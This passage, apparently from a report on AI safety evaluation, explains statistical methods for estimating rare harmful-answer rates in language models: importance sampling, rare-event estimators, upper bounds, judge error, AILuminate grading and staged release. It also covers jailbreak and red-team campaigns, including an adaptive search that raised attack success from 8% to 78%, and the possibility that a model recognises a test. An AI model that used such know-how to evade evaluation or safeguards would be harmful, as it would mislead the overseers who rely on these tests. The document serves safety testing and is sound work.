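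### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Extrapolation needs the failure probabilities of the worst test prompts, and these may be too small to measure by plain sampling. Importance sampling is an old method for such cases. The tester draws *k* answers from the altered copy and calculates

estimate of *q*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × the sum, over the harmful answers, of (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the copy)

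Each ratio is a weight that corrects for how much more often the copy gives that answer.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers.

| Answer | Probability under the original | Probability under the copy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | Counts as zero |
| Harmful answer A | 0.008% | 30% | 0.000267 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.002% | 20% | 0.0001 |

The true failure probability is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. If 100 answers from the copy include 33 of A and 19 of B, the estimate is (33 × 0.000267 + 19 × 0.0001)/100, or 0.0107%. An estimate from 100 of the copy's answers would typically be within about 12% of the truth. A tester who sampled 100 answers from the original model instead would have a 99% chance of seeing no failure, and would need about 750,000 answers to match the copy's precision.

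The copy in this example is unrealistically good. For one run to give a reliable estimate, the copy has to give every kind of harmful answer that the original gives, in roughly suitable proportions. Suppose instead that B accounts for 0.008% of the original's answers and A for 0.002%, and that the copy gives B only once in a million answers. Nearly every run of 100 answers would then miss B and give an estimate of about 0.002%, five times too low. About one run in 10,000 would include a B, whose weight of 80 would push the estimate to 80%. The estimate is still unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible runs is exactly right, but a tester who does one run would almost certainly be misled.

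### How well it worked on harmful requests

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the small failure probabilities in their rewriting experiment. To check the method, they compared its estimates on StrongREJECT's requests with direct sampling of 10,000 answers per request from each of five open models. The estimates agreed with direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. When they measured flattery and invented facts instead of harmful answers, the saving was also larger for rarer behavior.

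The check is weaker for the rarest failures. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a failure, directly sampling 10,000 answers has a 37% chance of finding none, and the comparison left out requests for which sampling found none. Some published estimates are far smaller, including one of five in a trillion for Phi-4. At that rate, direct sampling would need about 200 billion answers, on average, to find one failure.

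Angell and colleagues then asked whether the estimates could predict the risk from rephrasings that they had set aside. If *F* is the share of prompts whose failure probability is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds it is

1 − *F*ⁿ

They estimated *F* from a random 30% of the rewriting experiment's 7,725 rewrites of 309 requests. The predictions closely matched the results for the other 70% at a range of thresholds.

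This is good evidence about new wordings of familiar requests, but not about new requests. Each request had 25 rewrites, so the chance that none of them fell into the 30% was about one in 7,500, and nearly every request appeared on both sides of the split. The prediction also used the measured shares without extending a line beyond them. If none of the roughly 2,300 measured rewrites had exceeded a threshold, the formula would have predicted that no new one ever would. Angell and colleagues suggest using these estimates as the input to Jones and colleagues' line, which could address that problem, but they didn't try it.

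### Searching over prompts

A tester can also apply importance sampling to the choice of prompts, drawing more of those that seem likely to fail and giving each one less weight. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced "low probability estimation" for language models, which means estimating how often prompts from a precisely defined distribution produce a given kind of output when that output is too rare for plain sampling. Earlier work had considered this problem for image recognition.

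They studied averages to learn about the worst case. If the failure rate over a distribution is *p*, and *D*(*x*) is the probability of drawing prompt *x*, then *x* can't have a failure probability above *p*/*D*(*x*), because its contribution to the failure rate can't exceed the total. If researchers could establish a failure rate of one in a billion over a list of 9,765,625 equally likely phrasings, it would follow that no phrasing on the list fails more than 1% of the time.

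Wu and Hilton started with a much simpler problem than refusals. They estimated how often random strings of tokens made three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, choose one particular next token. They used about 4.3 billion random prompts to find the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling over prompts did best. Their alternative, activation extrapolation, records the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token, splits each record into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent. This turns *n* real cases into *n*² artificial ones. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. They remained interested in it because importance sampling has to find at least one prompt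 that fails. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, yet the probability of that code is easy to calculate by treating the output as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused the same benchmark and found that the ranking of methods depends heavily on the scoring. For the rarest events, importance sampling over prompts often found no failing prompts and so gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring couldn't handle zeros, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A tester wouldn't have those probabilities in practice, since the test is meant to estimate them.

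Parulekar and Liu's scoring rule accepts zeros and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also built an estimator that approaches the rare event in stages, much as a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. When both kinds of error counted about equally, this estimator did better than activation extrapolation on two of the three models and about as well on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, activation extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. A safety team might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates, but the method's estimates would be a poor guide to how often failures happen.

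Even the reference values were imprecise, because an event with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which leaves a relative error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimator as "not a formal safety-certification method". It works with numbers inside the model, and some of the internal states it finds may not correspond to any text a user could type.

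### Larger models and limited access

Several groups have since moved beyond tiny models. Kim and colleagues used a program that learned which versions of grade-school math problems a model tends to get wrong. They sampled more of those versions, then weighted the results to correct for the oversampling. Among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate, the estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. Kim and colleagues mention refusals as a motivation but didn't test them. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes general tools for estimating and exploring rare outputs. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measured the readability of stories from a small model.

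Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's internal numbers, so outsiders cannot use it to test a commercial chatbot. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only prompts and answers. A program turns random numbers into strings of tokens, sends these to the model and moves in stages towards prompts that produce more extreme answers. It worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations.

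They measured excessively long output on those two models, which suits a staged method because the length shows whether the program is getting closer. A refusal gives much less indication of how close the model came to complying. Prompts built from random numbers also don't represent what people write, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the probabilities as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in use.

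### Why an estimate is not a bound

The upper bound from a clean test of independent prompts holds however the model works inside, but extrapolation and importance sampling each rely on an assumption the tester can't fully check. Extrapolation assumes a shape for the curve beyond the test, and importance sampling assumes that the copy fails in the same ways as the original.

To avoid relying on the copy alone, a tester could draw 500 answers to a prompt from the original model and 500 from the copy. But a kind of harmful answer that the copy never gives could appear only among the original's 500. If none appeared there, that kind could still make up as much as 0.6% of the original's answers, by the rule of three. The copy's answers improve the estimate only for the kinds of failure that the copy shows, so they don't lower this limit.

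Judge errors affect these estimates too. In the three-answer example, a refusal has a weight of 2 because the original gives it twice as often as the copy does. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal among the 100 answers, the estimate would rise from about 0.01% to 2%. On average, false alarms and missed failures distort the result as much as they do in plain sampling. But people can read all the answers when there are 500 instead of 750,000.

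The altered copy also produces many harmful answers, which can be used to measure the judge's detection rate. These answers are probably closer to the original model's failures than another model's would be, and the weights show which of them the original is most likely to give.

### What a developer could do with the numbers

A developer choosing between two models that both passed will often find a rough estimate more useful than identical upper bounds. Even estimates that were off by a factor of 50 would still show the difference between the two invented models at 100,000 prompts. The estimates also show which prompts come closest to failing, so the developer can examine those before any user finds them.

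To search for failures on a fixed budget, Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between a cheap model that writes many attack prompts and an expensive one that writes fewer but better ones. Choices based on the forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed in effect by more than a factor of 100.

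They also suggest continuing to measure after release, when the prompts come from real users. The highest failure probability found so far can then serve as a warning signal. A developer could compare the forecast for the first 100,000 requests with the actual results before relying on the same line to forecast the next ten million.

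## What could a defensible safety claim say?

After testing a model, a developer has to put the result into words. "The model robustly refuses harmful requests" is short, but readers can't check it. A claim they could check would be longer, like this invented one:

> We tested how often Model A, version 3.2, helps people commit fraud. Using our classifier, we found every account that sent our chatbot an English request for such help in September 2026. We drew 3,000 of these accounts at random, took one such request at random from each, and kept all 3,000 requests out of training. We sent each request to the model once, with the conversation that came before it and with our public chatbot's system prompt, settings and filters. Our judge flagged 14 answers, and our reviewers confirmed one as a failure. In a separate check, the same judge and reviewers caught 190 of 200 answers known to be harmful.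 With 95% confidence, the failure rate for requests drawn this way is below 0.21%. This claim expires on 31 March 2027, or as soon as we change the model, the system prompt or the filters.

### How the claim fits together

The 0.21% combines two limits, each with a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5%. One confirmed failure in 3,000 answers puts the rate of failures that the judge and reviewers would catch below 0.186%. The judge and reviewers caught 190 of 200 harmful answers, which means they catch at least 91% of failures, provided the 200 resemble the model's own failures. Dividing 0.186% by 0.91 gives 0.204%, which the developer rounds up to 0.21%.

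The sampling unit is the account. Someone who sent 500 fraudulent requests in September counts once, so a few very active users can't dominate the sample. But the claim also gives little weight to people who keep rewording a request until it works. A developer who wanted the rate per request would sample from all the requests and allow for the correlation between requests from the same account.

The expiry date has to be a guess about how long users will keep wording their requests roughly as they did in September. The other condition matters more, because a new version can be worse than the old one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI changed what those two models refuse after finding that they resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat the safeguards) less well than before.

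The same test could lie behind both the long claim and the short one, but readers can infer very different things from them.

| What a reader wants to know | The full claim | "The model robustly refuses" |
|---|---|---|
| How many of a million such requests could produce a failure? | Up to about 2,100, with 95% confidence | No way to tell |
| Does any phrasing get a harmful answer? | Yes, at least one did | The wording suggests not |
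| Is the model safe against someone who keeps trying? | The claim doesn't cover this | The wording suggests so |
| Does the result hold for other harms or languages? | The claim doesn't cover this | No way to tell |
| Does it hold for the next version? | No, the claim expires | No way to tell |
| What would count against it? | A similar test with a failure rate clearly above 0.21% | Nothing definite, since "robustly" has no number |

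### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer would fill in for each model and category of harm. The invented claim covers the basic ones: the harm, how the tester obtained the answers, what counts as one trial, the numbers of trials, failures and answers per prompt, and the upper bound. Other fields cover the correlation between related prompts, the smallest difference the test was designed to detect, and results on kinds of attack the developer hadn't prepared for.

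The last field covers whether the harm might be too rare for any practical test to detect. If so, Kaur wants the developer to state that a test with no failures can't certify the model for this harm, and to name the other evidence the developer relies on.

The template has no separate fields for the judge's error rate, the system prompt or an expiry date, all of which can change what a result means. Kaur describes filling it in as mostly a matter of reporting, not new measurement. That is true of the counts. Only one result in the nine public documents Kaur reviewed came with exact numbers of both failures and trials. It would take real work to fill in other fields, such as how often the same testing procedure would break a model whose risk is acceptable.

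Even a complete template can mislead if the developer ran five tests and published the best one. Kaur therefore wants developers to register the harms, target rates, sampling method and decision rule before they test.

### What AILuminate reports

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a public safety benchmark called AILuminate. MLCommons says the benchmark covers 12 hazard categories, with 12,000 private prompts per language for the official test and another 12,000 public ones for practice.

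*AILuminate* (2025) grades a system by the share of its answers that break the benchmark's rules. For "Excellent", that share must be below 0.1%. The other grades compare it with a reference share. "Very Good" means at most half the reference, "Good" up to 1.5 times, "Fair" up to three times, and "Poor" three times or more. The reference is the worse of the scores from the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system's grade can therefore fall when small open-weight models improve, even if its own answers stay the same.

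MLCommons would grade a system with 11 violations in 12,000 answers "Excellent", but the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.15%. To show a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, the system could have at most six violations. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately. If the prompts are evenly split, each hazard has about 1,000, and even with no violations the 95% upper bound for a hazard would be 0.3%.

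These figures assume a perfect judge, and the *AILuminate* paper names judge error as the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of the choice of prompts and the randomness of answers. The designers tuned the judge to miss as few violations as possible, so it raises many false alarms. The resulting error band can span several grades. MLCommons still publishes the grades on its results page without error bands.

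A judge's false alarms also distort the relative grades, by making every system look closer to the reference. The paper argues that these grades suffer less because the reference's score has the same bias, but a shared bias doesn't cancel out of a ratio. Suppose a system really fails on 0.5% of prompts and the reference on 2%. The ratio is 0.25, which earns "Very Good". If the judge catches every violation but also flags 2% of acceptable answers, the measured rates are about 2.5% and 4.0%, so the ratio rises to 0.63 and the grade drops to "Good".

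They could also make the top grade unattainable, even for a model that never fails. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system has received "Excellent" on either that benchmark or the main one.

In its answers to common questions about the jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons describes the judge's error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". On its results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, it warns that the tests have only "negative predictive power", so a good result means only that they found no critical weakness. This understates what the tests can show, because with 12,000 prompts and a judge whose error rates are known, a low failure count puts an upper bound on the failure rate for prompts of that kind.

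AILuminate's rules on versions and expiry are better than most. Companies may advertise a result only for the system prompt, weights and safety features that MLCommons tested, and they must label results from retired versions of the benchmark as obsolete.

Evaluators also need to check the judge separately in each language. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which several countries translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Automatic judges' verdicts differed materially from human experts' in several of the languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. A judge's detection rate in English would therefore be a poor estimate of its rate in Telugu.

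### What system cards report

Developers vary in how much detail they report about their tests. Anthropic says which system prompt it used to get its scores and gives some margins of error. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap that wide is probably real for any test of reasonable size, but a reader needs the number of requests to put a bound on Astra's failure rate. The 95% upper bound would be about 12.5% with 200 requests and 9.6% with 2,000.

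The system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, an earlier model from 2026, contains a claim much closer to the invented one. Based on the kinds of conversation people had with its predecessor, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate the harassment policy, even without the company's other safeguards. The claim specifies a prompt distribution, a policy and a configuration, and it concerns ordinary use rather than a deliberately hard test.

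The figure implies 466 violations per million outputs, but most of those million have nothing to do with harassment. If one output in 1,000 responded to a request that the model should refuse, 466 violations could mean that the model failed on almost half of such requests. Four decimal places also suggest great precision, but with plain sampling it would take about 820,000 outputs to estimate a rate this low to within 10%.

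In an August 2026 update, OpenAI warned that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare the new scores directly with those in earlier system cards. A safety claim should therefore give the date and version of both the test and the model for each score.

### What an expert campaign adds

Developers also hire experts who spend hours or days trying to get a harmful answer, adapting their prompts to the model's earlier replies. Their attempts provide evidence about the determined user, whom the invented claim leaves out. In a preliminary study described in *AILuminate*, an automated search that adapted its prompts raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

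Because each prompt in a campaign depends on the ones before it, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred prompts. A second trial must start again with a different person or random seed and no shared information, so five experts who swap notes count as one trial.

By the usual formula, one clean campaign puts the chance that the next one succeeds below 95%, and ten put it below 26%. But even one campaign can be informative if it would usually succeed against an unsafe model and usually fail against a safe one. If the success rates are 0.9 and 0.1, a clean result has a 10% chance with an unsafe model and a 90% chance with a safe one, so it multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits, where each bit doubles the odds. Someone who thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should then be 90% sure that it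 is safe.

Now suppose the campaign succeeds against unsafe models with probability 0.9 and against safe ones with probability 0.85. A clean result is unusual in both cases and favors safety by a factor of only 1.5, or 0.58 bits. Five such results add up to 2.92 bits, less than one clean result from the other kind of campaign. To interpret a 90% success rate against unsafe models, a reader also needs the success rate against safe ones.

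Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts to get the same 3.17 bits when comparing failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. A developer should report the two results separately, because the prompts are evidence about how often ordinary requests fail, while the campaign is evidence about whether a skilled person can find a failure.

Kaur chose these success rates as illustrations, and measuring real ones is expensive. Suppose a developer runs ten campaigns against a model known to be unsafe and nine succeed, then runs ten against a model it considers acceptable and one succeeds. The estimated success rates are 0.9 and 0.1, but the 95% lower limit on the first is 0.61 and the 95% upper limit on the second is 0.39. If the developer uses these limits instead of the estimates, an unsuccessful campaign against a new model multiplies the odds that it is acceptable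 by 1.5 instead of nine.

### What 95% confidence guarantees

A regulator who adds up risks from several sources may want a single probability of failure, without a confidence level. Engineers faced this problem with the Sizewell B reactor. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall an informal argument from that time, in which experts who were fairly confident of a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands would claim only one in 1,000 and treat that as certain. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this step is justified.

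Suppose an expert believes with probability 1 − *x* that a system's failure probability is at most *y*, and is willing to say nothing more. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly *y* if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The chance that the next request fails is then at most

(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*

With 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000, the upper bound is 0.05 + 0.001 − 0.00005, or about 5.1%. The 5% doubt contributes fifty times as much to this bound as the claimed failure rate. To guarantee one in 1,000 this way, the Sizewell experts would have needed 99.91% confidence that the rate was at most one in 10,000.

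The 95% here has to be a degree of belief, not a confidence level. Someone who starts from a uniform prior reaches 95% after about 3,000 prompts with no failures, but their average estimate of the failure rate is then 0.033%, about 150 times lower than the rule's 5.1%. The rule is far too pessimistic here because it assigns the remaining 5% of belief to a model that always fails, while most of that belief is in failure rates just above one in 1,000.

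It is more reasonable when the doubt concerns the test itself. If the 5% is the chance that the model recognized the test, or that a bug counted every answer as a refusal, the true failure rate could be almost anything. Running more prompts through the same test wouldn't reduce that doubt.

Use without failures can lower the guaranteed figure quickly. Bishop and colleagues show that after *n* requests without a failure, the worst case assigns the doubtful share *x* to a failure rate low enough that the model could plausibly have passed them all. In the example with 95% confidence in one in 1,000, fifty clean requests lower the guaranteed figure from 5.1% to 0.14%. The requests must be new, representative of real use and scored without mistakes. However many there are, the figure never falls below *y* unless the expert also gives some probability to a lower rate.

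The 5.1% also applies only to a single request. If it were a fixed failure rate, at least one failure in 1,000 requests would be practically certain. But in the rule's worst case, there is a 5% chance that the model fails every time and a 95% chance that it fails on average once in 1,000 requests, so the chance of no failures in 1,000 requests is 35% (0.95 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

### Learning from real use

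Real use provides the new, representative requests that this calculation requires, and in far larger numbers than a test. Suppose a service receives 100 million messages a day, including 100,000 harmful requests, and its developer first releases a new model to a random 1% of users. In 30 days the model receives 30,000 harmful requests, ten times as many as in the invented test. If it refuses them all and monitoring would catch every failure, the upper bound on its failure rate falls to 0.01%.

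But in a trial release, each failure reaches a user. If the true rate is 0.1%, the trial release produces about 30 harmful answers in those 30 days, compared with 3,000 if everyone had received the model at once. The developer could limit the damage by withdrawing the model at the first failure it detects. If monitoring catches a share *s* of failures, the model gives an average of 1/*s* harmful answers before the developer withdraws it. That is about one if monitoring catches 91% of failures, and 100 if it catches 1%.

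Failures are harder to detect in deployment than in a test because harmful requests arrive mixed with everything else. Suppose the monitor flags one acceptable answer in 10,000. After a full release, reviewers would face about 10,000 false alarms a day and, at a failure rate of 0.1%, about 100 real failures. If the model were released to only 1% of users, they would face about 100 false alarms and one real failure a day, which a small team could read. Reading unflagged answers at random would hardly help, since only one message in a million would contain a failure.

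A small release may also miss the most dangerous users. Someone looking for a way around the safeguards might not be among the first 1% of users, and a phrasing they post online after the full release could produce thousands of failures in a day. Thirty days without observed failures among a few users is weak evidence that this won't happen.

OpenAI continues to monitor several categories of harmful content after launch and adjusts its safeguards when needed. Each adjustment produces a new system with a shorter track record, and the developer can apply earlier results to it only by assuming that the change made nothing worse.

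Littlewood and Strigini considered a similar approach for critical software. If nobody can show the required reliability before release, society could accept a less strict requirement for the early part of a system's life. They wanted people to make that choice openly, as a decision about acceptable risk, instead of claiming more than the technical evidence supports. A developer might defend releasing a model whose failure rate on fraud requests will remain uncertain for a month. But a single failure may be unacceptable when it could help someone with a weapon that could kill thousands, and in that case the evidence has to exist before release.
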